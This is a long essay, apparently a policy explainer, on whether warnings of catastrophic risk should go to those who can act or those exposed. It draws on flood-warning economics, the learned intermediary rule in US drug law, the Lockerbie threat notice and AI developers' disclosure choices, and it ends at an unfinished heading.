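# Whom to Warn of a Catastrophic Risk: Those Who Can Act or Those Who Are Exposed

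## Two ways of choosing whom to warn

A person or organisation that learns of a serious danger has to decide whom to warn. This decision arises in medicine, aviation security, disaster management and computer security. Companies that develop artificial intelligence also face it, because their systems may carry a catastrophic AI risk, meaning a risk of mass death or comparable damage from the misuse or loss of control of an AI system. One approach is to warn the people who can reduce the danger, and the other is to warn the people who would suffer from it. These are often the same people, but the choice is hard when most of those who would suffer can do very little.

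In an invented case, an engineer finds a flaw in the software that controls the floodgates of a large dam. An attacker who knew of the flaw could open every gate at once and flood the valley below. The engineer could draw up a list of the dam's operators, the company that sells the software and the government's dam inspectors, perhaps forty people who between them can repair the software or lock the gates by hand. Or the engineer could list everyone who lives in the valley, and hardly any name would appear on both lists.

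An addressee is a person or body that someone directs a warning to. If the engineer tells the forty but keeps the news from the people in the valley, the warning is targeted. A public warning is open to everyone.

### Hazard, exposure and capacity

Disaster agencies already have terms for most of this. *Hazard*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property, or social, economic or environmental harm. The definition excludes armed conflict but includes other dangers that people create, as well as storms and earthquakes.

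A person is exposed to a hazard if they would bear the harm, wherever they live. This meaning needs to be wider than the official one from UNDRR, which ties exposure to people and assets in "hazard-prone areas". The official definition works for hazards confined to particular places. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a disaster-risk website, illustrates it with two typhoons of 2013. Lekima peaked at around 240 kilometres an hour over the north-west Pacific and harmed nobody, while Haiyan, a month later, affected 11 million people. But a patient with a dangerous pill in the cupboard does not live in a hazard-prone area, and an engineered virus could reach any country.

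UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) defines capacity as the strengths and resources that an organisation, community or society has for managing risk, which can include institutions, leadership and social relationships. Someone choosing whom to warn has to assess each addressee separately, and an addressee may have direct capacity without indirect capacity, or the reverse. Direct capacity is the ability to reduce the harm by one's own action, such as patching software or leaving an area. Indirect capacity is the ability to reduce it by influencing those who have direct capacity, for example by voting, suing or protesting.

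Under the capacity criterion, a warning should go to those who can reduce the harm, and under the exposure criterion, to everyone who would bear it.

Both approaches have defenders. UNDRR's *Handbook on the use of Risk Knowledge for Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2024) is part of a United Nations initiative to provide early warning systems for all by 2027, which is close to adopting the exposure criterion as world policy. The policy also aims to ensure that everyone can act on a warning, since UNDRR's *Early warning system* lists "actionable" warnings and preparedness to respond among the things an effective system needs.

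The capacity criterion appears in *How to disclose a new x-risk* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in which the pseudonymous harsimony asked what someone should do after identifying a new existential or catastrophic risk. One reply recommended that they "disclose in the manner which maximally advantages good actors over bad actors", which means informing people who can help while keeping the information from people who might exploit the weakness. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different hazards. Publicizing an exploitable weakness may make it more dangerous, whereas warning people about a cyclone does not make it stronger.

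Some rules name both the people exposed to a threat and those who can act on it. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a directive that the US Director of National Intelligence signed in July 2015, applies when an intelligence agency learns of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must then warn the intended victim "or those responsible for protecting the intended victim, as appropriate". It may waive the duty if, for instance, the victim already knows, a warning would unduly endanger its sources, or there is no reasonable way to deliver one. The directive's examples don't include the victim's inability to do anything about the threat. Under a later statute, in *Title 50 War and National Defense* of the US Code, the head of an agency that warns a US person inside the country must also tell the director of the FBI and, if the person has federal protection,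 someone responsible for that protection. These rules have limited relevance to the valley, though, because the threats they cover have few targets, and the target of a murder plot can usually at least stay away from the place where the killer is waiting.

Combining exposure with capacity gives four groups, and the dam supplies a member of each:

- Exposed and able to act: a gate operator whose own house stands below the dam.
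- Able only: a programmer at the software company, a thousand kilometres away.
- Exposed only: a patient on a ventilator in the valley's hospital.
- Neither: a shopkeeper in another country.

The two criteria give the same answer for the operator and the shopkeeper but different answers for the programmer and the patient. Almost nobody would refuse to warn the programmer, so in practice the disagreement is about people like the patient.

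How many such people there are depends on what counts as capacity. If only direct capacity counts, nearly everyone in the valley is in the same group as the patient, since nobody there can repair the gates or knows which day to stay away. If indirect capacity counts too, most adults are no longer in that group, because they can call a newspaper, sue the dam's owner or vote against the minister. The capacity criterion then yields almost the same list as the exposure criterion. Much of what looks like moral disagreement may be disagreement about what counts as capacity.

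Quick judgements that other people are helpless may also be wrong. Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao (2006), in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, surveyed people at 446 flood-affected properties in England. An older model had assumed that people living alone and households with disabled or ill members could not act on a flood warning. The survey did not support that assumption, although vulnerable households saved somewhat less of their property.

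When an exposed person really cannot act, a warner may instead warn an intermediary whom the warner expects to protect or inform that person. For the patient on the ventilator, the intermediary would be the hospital.

### Notice, details and access

A warning can include at least three things, and different people can receive each. Notice is the news that a danger exists, details are the information people need to act, and access is having the protective tool. At the dam, notice would be "the gate software has a serious flaw", details would be which command fails and how to block it, and access would be a copy of the repaired program.

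Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software, sends the software's maker a detailed technical description of each flaw it finds and allows 90 days for a repair before publishing (Google Project Zero, 2019). In July 2025 the team announced a trial in which it also tells the public, within about a week of each report, which company received the report, which product it concerns, when it was filed and when the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025). The team withholds the technical details and any working attack code until the deadline. The public notice is meant mainly for firms that build the maker's component into their own products and have to pass the repair on. Neither the report nor the notice protects the owner of a phone, because, as Willis writes, a flaw "is only fixed" for the user after they download and install the update.

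Just telling people about a danger often does little good. A report for England's Environment Agency urged the flood service to stop asking "How can we warn lots of people?" and ask instead how to encourage effective responses. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* reports that finding from a study of flood losses. In the English survey, too, people who called their warning "very informative" had saved more of their belongings.

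An attacker also wants details most of all. Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, because the information may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The plainest kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. But Bostrom also describes idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest, and attention hazards, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. A warning can shorten an attacker's search through the many possible ways to do damage.

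So notice can also be dangerous. Willis denies that early notice will help attackers, calling it "an alert, not a blueprint", and argues that nobody is surprised any more that complex software has flaws. That seems right for a phone chip, which an attacker would already have assumed was flawed. It is less convincing for the dam, because one program controls the gates and an attacker who had never thought about dams would now know where to look.

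Silence also carries risks. Bostrom notes that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. Trying to conceal information can attract an adversary's interest. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power rests chiefly on their access to secrets. This concern is relevant when the people who ask for a targeted warning are the same people a public warning would embarrass.

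### How much harm a warning averts

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

harm averted = p × L × a × s − C

Here *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss if it happens, *a* is the chance that the recipient acts on the warning, *s* is the share of the loss that acting prevents, and *C* is the costs of warning, in the same unit as the loss.

Flood economists use a formula of the same form, and the product shrinks quickly as the factors are multiplied. Tunstall and colleagues take a home with £30,000 of potential damage. Its contents account for 52% of that, and residents can move only 41% of the contents, so perfect warning and perfect effort would save about 21% of the damage. But only 38% of the residents surveyed received any warning. People with less than eight hours' notice saved 55% of what was at risk, and people with more time saved 71%. Multiplying these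 figures gives a saving of between 4.5% and 5.8% of the damage, or £1,337 to £1,726 per home.

The same survey shows that *a* is easy to overstate. Households that had a warning saved £2,373 on average, but households without one saved £1,552 by using their own judgement. The warning accounts for only the difference of £821, or perhaps less if the two groups differed in other ways.

The figures in the dam example are all invented, and *C* is set at zero. An attack has a 1% chance and would kill 10,000 people, so the expected deaths are 100. If the engineer warns the operators, they have a 50% chance of acting, and acting prevents 60% of the loss. The residents cannot tell when the gates might open, so only one in ten does anything, and this prevents 2% of the loss.

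| Who hears the warning | Chance of the attack | Chance of acting × share prevented | Expected deaths that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | none | 100 |
| Operators only | 1% | 50% × 60% | 70 |
| Residents only | 1% | 10% × 2% | 99.8 |
| Everyone, and public pressure moves the operators | 1% | 60% × 60% | 64 |
| Everyone, including attackers | 1.3% | 60% × 60% | 83.2 |

The last two rows ignore what the residents achieve by their own action, which comes to less than 0.2 deaths.

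If the engineer has to choose between the two lists, warning the operators saves an expected 30 lives, while warning the residents saves a fifth of one. The capacity criterion is most persuasive in a case like this. But warning the residents matters much more if they can put pressure on the operators. If their anger raises the operators' chance of acting from 50% to 60%, it prevents another 6 expected deaths, thirty times what the residents could prevent by themselves. Indirect capacity can therefore justify a public warning on grounds of harm alone.

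Attackers can cancel the advantage of a public warning. If the warning also raises the chance of an attack to 1.3%, it leaves 83.2 expected deaths, which is worse than telling only the operators but still better than telling nobody. With these numbers, the public warning loses its advantage once the chance of attack passes about 1.09%, a rise of less than a tenth. No engineer could estimate the effect of an announcement on unknown attackers that precisely. The engineer might wait to tell the valley until the operators have repaired the gates. That would remove most of the danger from attackers, but it would also remove the pressure that was supposed to get the gates repaired.

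The costs in *C* are also hard to estimate. The usual worry is that people stop listening after false alarms. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, models this mathematically. In the model, people's response depends on their memory of how good earlier alerts were, and a longer lead time has to be traded against more false alerts. But Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that one false alarm does not usually weaken the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, and compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house did not burn. Estimates of these costs and benefits are imprecise even in relatively well-studied cases. For the European flood-forecasting system, one analysis put the return on each euro between 4 and 409 euros.

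### What the formula leaves out

The patient on the ventilator has no chance of acting, so the product is zero, and by this formula it is better to say nothing if the warning would do any harm, even one bad night's sleep. The policy analyst Geoffrey Sommer has drawn the same conclusion about asteroids, holding that a warning nobody can act on is pointless. That follows if averting harm is the only reason to warn anyone. But the formula omits any claim the patient may have to be told regardless of what he could do with the news.

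Ordinary moral opinion does not settle whether he has one. The Online Ethics Center describes the conventional view that people who know of a life-threatening danger to others, and can warn them without serious harm to themselves, ought to do so. As stated, this view does not require that the others be able to act. But it accompanies a case in which a researcher knows that a particular person is at risk of catching a fatal disease. That person could presumably protect herself once she knew, and the duty to tell her might rest entirely on her being able to do so.

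The formula also doesn't account for who survives. It treats seventy expected deaths the same whether the operators stay at their posts or first drive their own families out of the valley, though the neighbours would surely see a difference.

Five moral reasons bear on the choice of addressees:

- Harm prevention favours whichever warning leaves the fewest people dead or injured.
- Equal treatment counts against giving some exposed people a chance to save themselves while others, in the same danger, hear nothing.
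- Running one's own life may call for the truth about a danger even when one cannot escape it, since people make plans, and make peace, in the light of what they expect.
- Accountability requires that people hear of a danger before they can hold anyone to answer for it.
- Consent to imposed risk matters when the danger comes from somebody's decision, because those who must live with a risk can neither accept nor refuse it if they do not know that it exists.

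## Prescription drugs: warning the doctor instead of the patient

American law on prescription drugs has followed the capacity criterion for more than half a century, mainly because judges think it prevents more injuries. A lawnmower manufacturer has to warn the people who will use its mowers, but a prescription drug manufacturer generally meets its duty by warning the prescribing doctor, even though the patient is the one who may be hurt. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule.

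In *Larkin v. Pfizer*, Justice Cooper of the Kentucky Supreme Court traced the rule to a 1948 case in which a doctor had prescribed a thirteen-month-old child four times the proper dose of a suppository. A New York court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer, which had described the product only to doctors and had no reason to expect a doctor to prescribe it without knowing that information. Judge McManus (1967), writing for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, named the rule in *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, which courts usually date to 1966. He reasoned that if the doctor knows of a side effect and its symptoms, "there is an excellent chance that injury to the patient can be avoided".

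The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often guide judges, wrote the rule down in 1998 as section 6(d) of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The section requires drug makers to give reasonable warnings to doctors and other providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm", and to warn the patient when the maker knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. Whom the maker must warn therefore depends on who can reduce the harm, with the patient as a substitute for the provider.

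Robert Larkin was a 69-year-old paraplegic who could still get about on crutches. He took two drugs his doctor gave him, one for sinusitis and one for pain. He developed blisters, his skin came away, and after about ten days in a burn unit he needed a wheelchair. The makers had told doctors that both drugs could occasionally cause this reaction. Larkin's doctor knew this but had not mentioned it, and testified that he had no time to go through every possible reaction with his patients. The Kentucky court adopted the rule by four votes to three. Cooper wrote that a proper warning to the doctor was enough, whether or not the doctor passed it on.

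Courts in thirty-four states had already adopted the rule when West Virginia's highest court rejected it in 2007, in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*. Starcher (2007), a concurring judge, called it a "giant toothless tiger". In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, Owens (2022) found that every state followed the rule in some form, although the count relied partly on the drug company's brief.

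### Why a warned doctor can save more lives

Cooper gives three reasons for the rule. The best, in his view, is that a doctor knows both the drug and the patient and can judge whether the drug suits the patient. Makers also have no good way to reach each patient. And a patient who reads a list of every possible side effect may be scared into giving up a drug that would have helped.

Invented numbers make the argument easier to assess. Suppose 100,000 people take a heart drug that prevents 200 deaths and causes 50. Forty of those 50 deaths occur among the tenth of patients who have a kidney problem that only a medical test can reveal.

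If the company warns only the patients, and a random tenth of them stop taking the drug, 5 fewer people die from the drug but 20 more die from heart disease, so the warning causes 15 more deaths overall. If the company warns the doctors, they can test everyone and move the vulnerable tenth to a harmless drug that works half as well. That prevents 40 deaths but causes 10, saving 30 lives overall.

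This argument holds even if patients are sensible. A sensible patient who reads that the drug kills one person in 2,000 and saves one in 500 will take it. But it kills one in 250 people with the kidney problem, and she can't tell whether she is one of them. Before she is tested, she has good reason to prefer a system that warns her doctor, even if she hears less herself. The harm-prevention argument is therefore strongest when it is based on the interests of the patients whom the warning bypasses, because they are safer when it goes to someone who can use it to protect them.

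The argument supports warning the doctor more strongly than it supports not warning the patient. If half the doctors forget the test, a patient who knows about it can ask for it. To justify warning the doctor *instead of* the patient, one must also show that telling the patient would do more harm than good. The judgments offer little evidence of this. Cooper cites a legal treatise to support the worry that frightened patients will give up useful drugs, but cites no count of how many do.

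### Where nobody weighs the individual case

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Wyeth, the vaccine's maker, had packed a slip describing the risk with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist had not read it. A Wyeth salesman had told the regional medical society about the risk while helping it organise the clinics. Neither he nor the society passed this information to the pharmacist, and the posters did not include it.

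In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Wyeth should have warned the people taking the vaccine or obliged the medical society to warn them. The vaccine was legally a prescription drug, but the clinics gave it to everyone who came, and no doctor weighed the risk for each person. One judge dissented because the society knew the danger and had chosen to go ahead.

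The figures in the case count against the view that warnings serve only to prevent harm. The Surgeon General put the vaccine's risk at less than one case per million doses, though higher for adults. An official report of September 1962 expected about 0.9 cases per million from natural infection among people over twenty in 1962, the year before Davis took the vaccine. Merrill concluded that Davis's risk was about the same with the vaccine as without it. A warning would therefore have averted almost no expected harm, whichever way Davis chose. Merrill required one anyway, because the balance was close enough to call for "a true choice judgment, medical or personal", which neither Wyeth nor the medical society could make for everyone in town.

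The Fifth Circuit recognised the same exception in Reyes v. Wyeth (1974). Most courts now let a vaccine maker leave the warning to a public purchaser, such as the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), if the maker has given the purchaser all the relevant information and either obliges it to warn people or reasonably relies on it to do so. In Mazur v. Merck (1992), the judges considered whether Merck had reasonably relied on the CDC's promise to warn people, regardless of whether the CDC had actually done so.

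A few courts have made an exception for contraceptive pills. A Massachusetts court reasoned in 1985 that a woman on the pill makes much of the decision herself and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year. Nearly every other court to consider this exception has rejected it.

In Perez v. Wyeth (1999), New Jersey's highest court decided that a company that advertises a prescription drug to the public may owe the public a warning too, since it is hard for such a company to argue that it cannot reach patients. New Jersey remains the only state with this exception. David Dearinger, who alleged that he had a stroke less than two hours after taking Cialis, asked Washington's Supreme Court to adopt it, but the court refused because a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug. Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) reports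 that he lost a federal appeal in March 2026 because he had not shown that the lack of a warning caused his injury.

A lawyers' group cited two medical-journal articles to Owens as evidence that advertising changes what doctors prescribe. She replied that the law requires doctors to use independent judgement, and that the court could presume they do. That presumption seems hasty, because the law can settle what doctors ought to do, but how they respond to patients who ask for an advertised drug is a question of fact. A company that has paid to influence doctors' choices is also in a poor position to rely on their independence.

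Sometimes warning the doctor is appropriate but not enough. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon. The surgeon judges whether the robot suits the patient, but the hospital decides which surgeons may use it, and a warning to one surgeon does not help the hospital make that decision well.

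Courts are still extending the rule. In June 2026 an Illinois appeal court applied it to infant formula that hospital staff feed to premature babies through a tube, so the maker need not warn the parents. Formula needs no prescription, but Yeary (2026), on a blog for defence lawyers, argues that choosing it is like prescribing a drug, since specialists choose the feed after reviewing each baby's weight, age and illnesses. The ruling overturned a $60 million verdict, and the law firm AGG expected a retrial (*Illinois Appellate Court Extends Learned Intermediary Doctrine, Overturns $60 Million NEC Verdict*).

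### The patient's right to refuse

The obvious objection to telling only the doctor is that it seems to give the decision to the wrong person. Patients decide what happens to their own bodies, and they may weigh the risks differently from even a careful doctor. Some people would rather live with severe pain than risk losing their memory.

Defenders of the rule reply that it determines who speaks to the patient, and that the patient still decides. Doctors have their own duty to disclose a treatment's important risks and obtain consent. The maker informs the doctor, who explains the risk in terms that fit the patient's condition.

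Michelle Himes's case tested this reply. Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help her. She then had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the patient's head to cause a seizure. She sued Somatics, which made the device, saying it had not told her doctor of a risk of permanent brain damage and memory loss. Somatics answered that a stronger warning would have changed nothing, because her doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway.

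Groban (2024), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, rejected that answer. The manufacturer still had to warn only the doctor. But a patient could win by proving that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, against the doctor's advice. The patient's own testimony that she would have refused was not enough, because hindsight distorts it. Groban conceded that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor thought necessary to save the patient's life.

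The Ninth Circuit (2024) then sent the case back to the trial court, which in October 2024 left the question to a jury. The doctor had testified that he would have put such a warning in his consent form, and Himes had evidence that she could have tried other treatments, such as individual therapy. Drug & Device Law's *California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post-Himes* (2024), a defence-side post, objects that nobody had offered Himes individual therapy, so a person in her position could not have preferred it. This objection is not very convincing, because a patient who hears that a treatment may permanently damage her memory can ask about alternatives.

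Himes had direct capacity because she could refuse the treatment. Prescription drugs are therefore an easier case for the capacity criterion than that of the patient on a ventilator below the dam, who cannot refuse anything. When the doctor passes the warning on, it reaches two people who can prevent the injury.

The warning does not always reach the patient. Makers have to tell doctors about any risk that is more than negligible and not already known to the profession, while Kentucky's consent law covers only "substantial risks", so a doctor may be warned of a rare but terrible reaction without having to tell the patient. Larkin's doctor did not think the skin reaction was common enough to discuss, and the makers had no duty to tell Larkin. Larkin had a claim against the doctor if the law required him to disclose the risk, but otherwise everyone had complied with the law and Larkin still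 did not know about it. The reply from informed consent therefore works only for risks that a doctor must disclose.

### When a supplier may rely on a buyer

Doctors are unusual intermediaries because they have professional training and a legal duty to their patients. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered a less reassuring intermediary, the pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the company's asbestos cement pipe between 1969 and 1979. The pipe left a dusty residue and carried no warning. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. Webb sued Special Electric, which had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville.

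Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn such an expert buyer. Johns-Manville had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s, and an expert witness for Webb knew of no American company that understood the material better. The jury nevertheless assigned 18% of the blame to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville. The court upheld the verdict because a buyer's expertise protects people further down the supply chain only if the buyer uses it. A supplier may leave the warning to the buyer only if the buyer knows or should know of the danger, and the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on.

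Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on three factors:

- The gravity of the risk, meaning both how bad the harm is and how likely. With an extremely dangerous material, the supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns people.
- The likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on, given its knowledge, its reputation and any legal duty to warn. A manufacturer may have a motive to keep quiet if a warning would put customers off.
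- Whether the supplier could warn the users directly. A firm that ships raw material by the tanker-load may have no idea who they are.

An earlier Californian case about ski bindings had the opposite result: the maker could rely on a rental shop to warn skiers. The maker had told the shop that the bindings did not work with certain boots and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no effective way to warn each skier, and the shop was itself liable if it failed to warn its customers.

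Two of the seven judges in Webb's case thought the majority had still been too lenient. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye objected to letting a supplier assume that a buyer knows of a danger just because the buyer *should* know. Putting a warning in a sales contract costs almost nothing, and if each firm in the chain assumes that the next one knows, nobody gives a warning. Her point seems right for any danger serious enough to kill, since leaving out the warning saves so little.

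These cases suggest four conditions for warning an intermediary in place of the exposed person:

- Knowledge. The intermediary understands this particular danger. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but the evidence did not establish that it knew how much worse crocidolite was.
- Ability. The intermediary can reduce the harm, or can reach the exposed people so that they can. The pharmacist in West Yellowstone could have passed on a warning but could not judge who should take the vaccine.
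- A duty to the exposed person. The intermediary answers to that person, as a doctor does to a patient, and the person has some remedy if it fails.
- A real likelihood of acting. The warner has grounds to expect action, and knows of nothing that points the other way.

A warning to an intermediary can avert harm only if the intermediary has the knowledge and ability to act on it and is likely to do so. A duty to act helps less directly, by making action more likely. It also gives the exposed person someone to hold responsible, which matters even when the intermediary would probably have acted anyway.

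### Governments and infrastructure operators as intermediaries

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its model might warn only a government or the companies that run power grids and water systems. No court seems to have applied the drug cases to such a warning, but the four conditions can still serve as a moral test.

| Condition | Government | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|
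| Knowledge | Only if the developer shares its test results and officials can assess them | Likely for flaws in its own systems, once it has the details |
| Ability | Can restrict a model or prepare emergency services, but may be unable to recall a model that thieves have copied | Can repair its own software, but can do nothing about an engineered virus |
| Duty to the exposed person | Usually owed to the public as a whole, so an injured person may have no claim | Owed to customers, through contracts and safety rules |
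| Likelihood of acting | Uncertain, since it may also want the model's economic or military benefits | High for repairs, because an attack would hurt the operator too; lower for telling customers |

An operator comes close to meeting the conditions when the danger is an attack on its own equipment, and much the same might be true of the banks that heard early about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in 2026. An operator does not meet the conditions when the danger does not pass through its systems. A government has a wider reach but a weaker duty to any particular person, and its other interests may discourage it from acting, just as Johns-Manville was discouraged by its interest in sales.

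In Mazur v. Merck, the CDC had promised to warn people, and Merck had given it the information it needed. The case suggests that these two facts might make reliance on a government reasonable. A developer that merely sends officials a report has no such promise. Because a catastrophic AI risk could do so much harm, the gravity factor in Webb's case would also require the developer to follow up and ask what officials had done with the report.

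The reply from informed consent is much weaker here. A doctor who learns of a serious side effect must usually discuss it with the patient, who can refuse the drug. Officials who learn of a dangerous model may have no duty to tell the public, and no individual can opt out of the risk. If the developer learns that the officials have neither acted nor told anyone, then, like Wyeth at West Yellowstone, it knows that its warning has gone no further and can no longer justify its own silence by pointing to the people it told.

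## The Lockerbie bombing: a threat notice that passengers never saw

An official who hears about a bomb threat to an airline may well have a ticket on that airline, whereas a doctor who hears from a drug company about a side effect is not usually taking the drug. A warning meant to help the official protect passengers can therefore also give the official a private chance to escape. Many people believed that this had happened before a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988. Their anger led to a law that restricts whom American officials may warn.

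### From Helsinki to Lockerbie

On 5 December 1988 an anonymous man called the US embassy in Helsinki. He said that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am aircraft flying from Frankfurt to the United States. The fullest account of what officials did next comes from the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which President George H. W. Bush created after the victims' families pressed for an inquiry.

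The embassy alerted Washington, and a security officer at the Frankfurt consulate told Pan Am. On 7 December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw airline security, issued a bulletin about the call before anyone had fully assessed whether the threat was credible. The bulletin was "solely for the use of U.S. carriers and airport security personnel", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Policy*, published within days of the bombing.

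In practice it circulated much more widely. The State Department forwarded the text to all its European posts and to embassies as distant as Singapore and Dakar, and the Defense Department sent it to its security units worldwide. The Commission conservatively estimated that thousands of government employees saw it.

Some of those employees, at the embassy in Moscow, were uneasy. Most of them flew home through Frankfurt. Raymond Smith, an embassy officer, later testified that he would have wanted his own family to have the information, and had then asked himself "what right do I have to use this information" without sharing it. The embassy told the FAA that it planned to warn its employees, got no reply, and posted a notice on 14 December. It also gave the notice to journalists, businesses, contractors and a school, so most of the roughly 2,000 Americans in Moscow could have seen it. The notice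 left travellers to decide for themselves whether to change their plans. No newspaper reported on it in the following week, and the government did not warn travellers elsewhere.

By 10 December the Finnish police had decided the call was not credible. Senior US officials agreed but did not tell the FAA, because they feared airlines would relax their precautions. The Moscow staff who posted the notice did not learn that the call was a hoax until April 1989.

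The bomb exploded on 21 December, killing all 259 people on the aircraft and 11 on the ground. The two-week period in the caller's warning had ended two days earlier, so even a traveller who had read the notice and taken it literally might have boarded Flight 103 without worrying.

### What investigators found

Every government that investigated the call concluded that it had nothing to do with the bombing, and the Commission found no evidence to the contrary.

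The more damaging allegation was that officials had saved themselves. Two days after the crash, the Los Angeles Times' *Making All Threats Public Would Play Into Terrorists' Hands, Airline Experts Say* reported that a dozen embassy employees in Moscow had changed their travel plans. The Commission's staff interviewed embassy personnel, checked their travel records and found one person who had done so, a civilian contractor who had swapped a Pan Am flight through Frankfurt on 16 December for a direct Pan Am flight on the 18th. A statistician found no unusual pattern of cancellations on Pan Am's flights from Frankfurt that month. Thirty-one US government personnel died on Flight 103, three of them from the State Department. Two civilians outside Moscow had heard something about the threat and boarded the flight anyway.

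The Commission accepted that nobody may ever know how many people quietly avoided Pan Am, but the evidence strongly suggests that there was no mass avoidance of the airline. Federal rules also made it hard for government travellers to switch from Pan Am, the only American airline serving Moscow.

So the selective warning probably saved nobody from Flight 103, but the families' complaint does not depend on whether it did. When the embassy posted its notice, its staff thought the threat might be real, and they gave one group of travellers a chance that others on the same route did not get.

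### Why officials did not tell passengers

The day after the bombing, State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley defended the policy in terms very close to the principle of warning those who can act. "We want to alert those people who can do something about the threat," she said, meaning airlines and airport security staff.

Officials and airlines gave several reasons for not warning passengers. One was the number of false threats, as US diplomatic posts had received 87 telephone threats of all kinds in three months. David Kyd of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, told the Los Angeles Times that travellers who heard every alert "might just become blase", and that a real terrorist who saw a public warning would attack a different airline. Industry representatives also feared that public warnings would let any disturbed person with a telephone shut down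 air travel. Bush, then president-elect, worried about drawing attention to terrorists, but said he would notify people if there was hard evidence of a threat to a specific flight or if nobody could contain the threat.

These are good reasons not to publicise every threat. The FAA counted 6,322 bomb threats against US aircraft between 1980 and 1989, and none came true. Some may still have been real, since extra security may have stopped some attacks. Even if it stopped none, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that the true share of real threats could be as high as about one in 2,100. Many travellers would change flights to avoid a risk of that size, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

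A year after Lockerbie, news of an anonymous threat to Northwest Airlines' 30 December 1989 flight from Paris to Detroit leaked to the press. The airline let passengers switch flights without penalty. About 130 people had reservations, but only a small fraction of the original passengers flew. The plane landed safely.

The same episode undermines Oakley's defence, because it shows that passengers can also act directly, by taking another flight. The argument about floods of hoaxes is also much weaker if officials publicise only credible threats, as the Commission pointed out.

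The people the FAA did warn did little in response. At Frankfurt, Pan Am's only change was to give extra screening to Finnish women and their companions. In a separate bulletin in November, the FAA had described a bomb that German police had found inside a radio cassette player. The FAA urged airlines to match checked bags to passengers, because an X-ray would probably miss such a device. Pan Am kept X-raying bags from other airlines without checking that their owners were on board. Investigators later concluded that the Lockerbie bomb had also been inside a radio cassette player, and the Commission thought that stricter matching of bags to passengers might have stopped it.

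The airlines had knowledge and the ability to act, two of the conditions that the drug and asbestos cases suggest for relying on an intermediary. But the FAA had no good reason to expect them to act, because it could not compel them to follow a bulletin and did not know whether they had received it. After the bombing, the FAA made its security directives compulsory and required airlines to acknowledge each one within 24 hours and document what they had done within 72.

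### When the Commission would tell the public

The Commission concluded in May 1990 that passengers have a right to hear about a threat if it is credible, if the information is specific enough to help them avoid or reduce the danger, and if officials cannot be sure of stopping it. It did not make these conditions a mechanical test, but wanted identifiable officials to make each decision and answer for it.

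Specific information about a threat does not always strengthen the case for warning the public. If officials know the flight and date, a warning would let passengers avoid the flight, but the airline could also search the plane thoroughly or cancel the flight. If officials know only the names and passport numbers of three possible bombers, the police can use that information but passengers can't.

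The Commission's own example falls between these. Intelligence analysts have good reason to believe that a terrorist group will bomb one airline's Madrid to New York service in the next month. The explosive is in an ordinary object of unknown shape, so extra searches will probably miss it. The airline runs about 12 flights a week on the route, and the Commission thought cancelling roughly 50 flights would be completely unreasonable. It would tell the public and let people choose whether to fly. Kyd's worry still applies, because the group might read the announcement and move the bomb to another airline, whose passengers have not been warned.

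The Commission was much less flexible about selective warnings. It said that the government must either restrict the information to people who need it for intelligence or security work or make it public, with "no middle ground." Officials who learn of a threat through their work must not use it to change the travel plans of their family or friends. This is a lot to ask of them. One embassy employee in Paris was angry to learn of the Helsinki warning only after his wife had flown on Pan Am that December.

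The Commission applied the same principle to security news for businesses. The State Department ran an electronic bulletin board that gave this news to American companies operating abroad, but not to individual travellers. The board had carried news of the radio cassette bombs but not the Helsinki warning. The Commission asked the department to make the board's contents available to everyone.

### What Congress wrote into law

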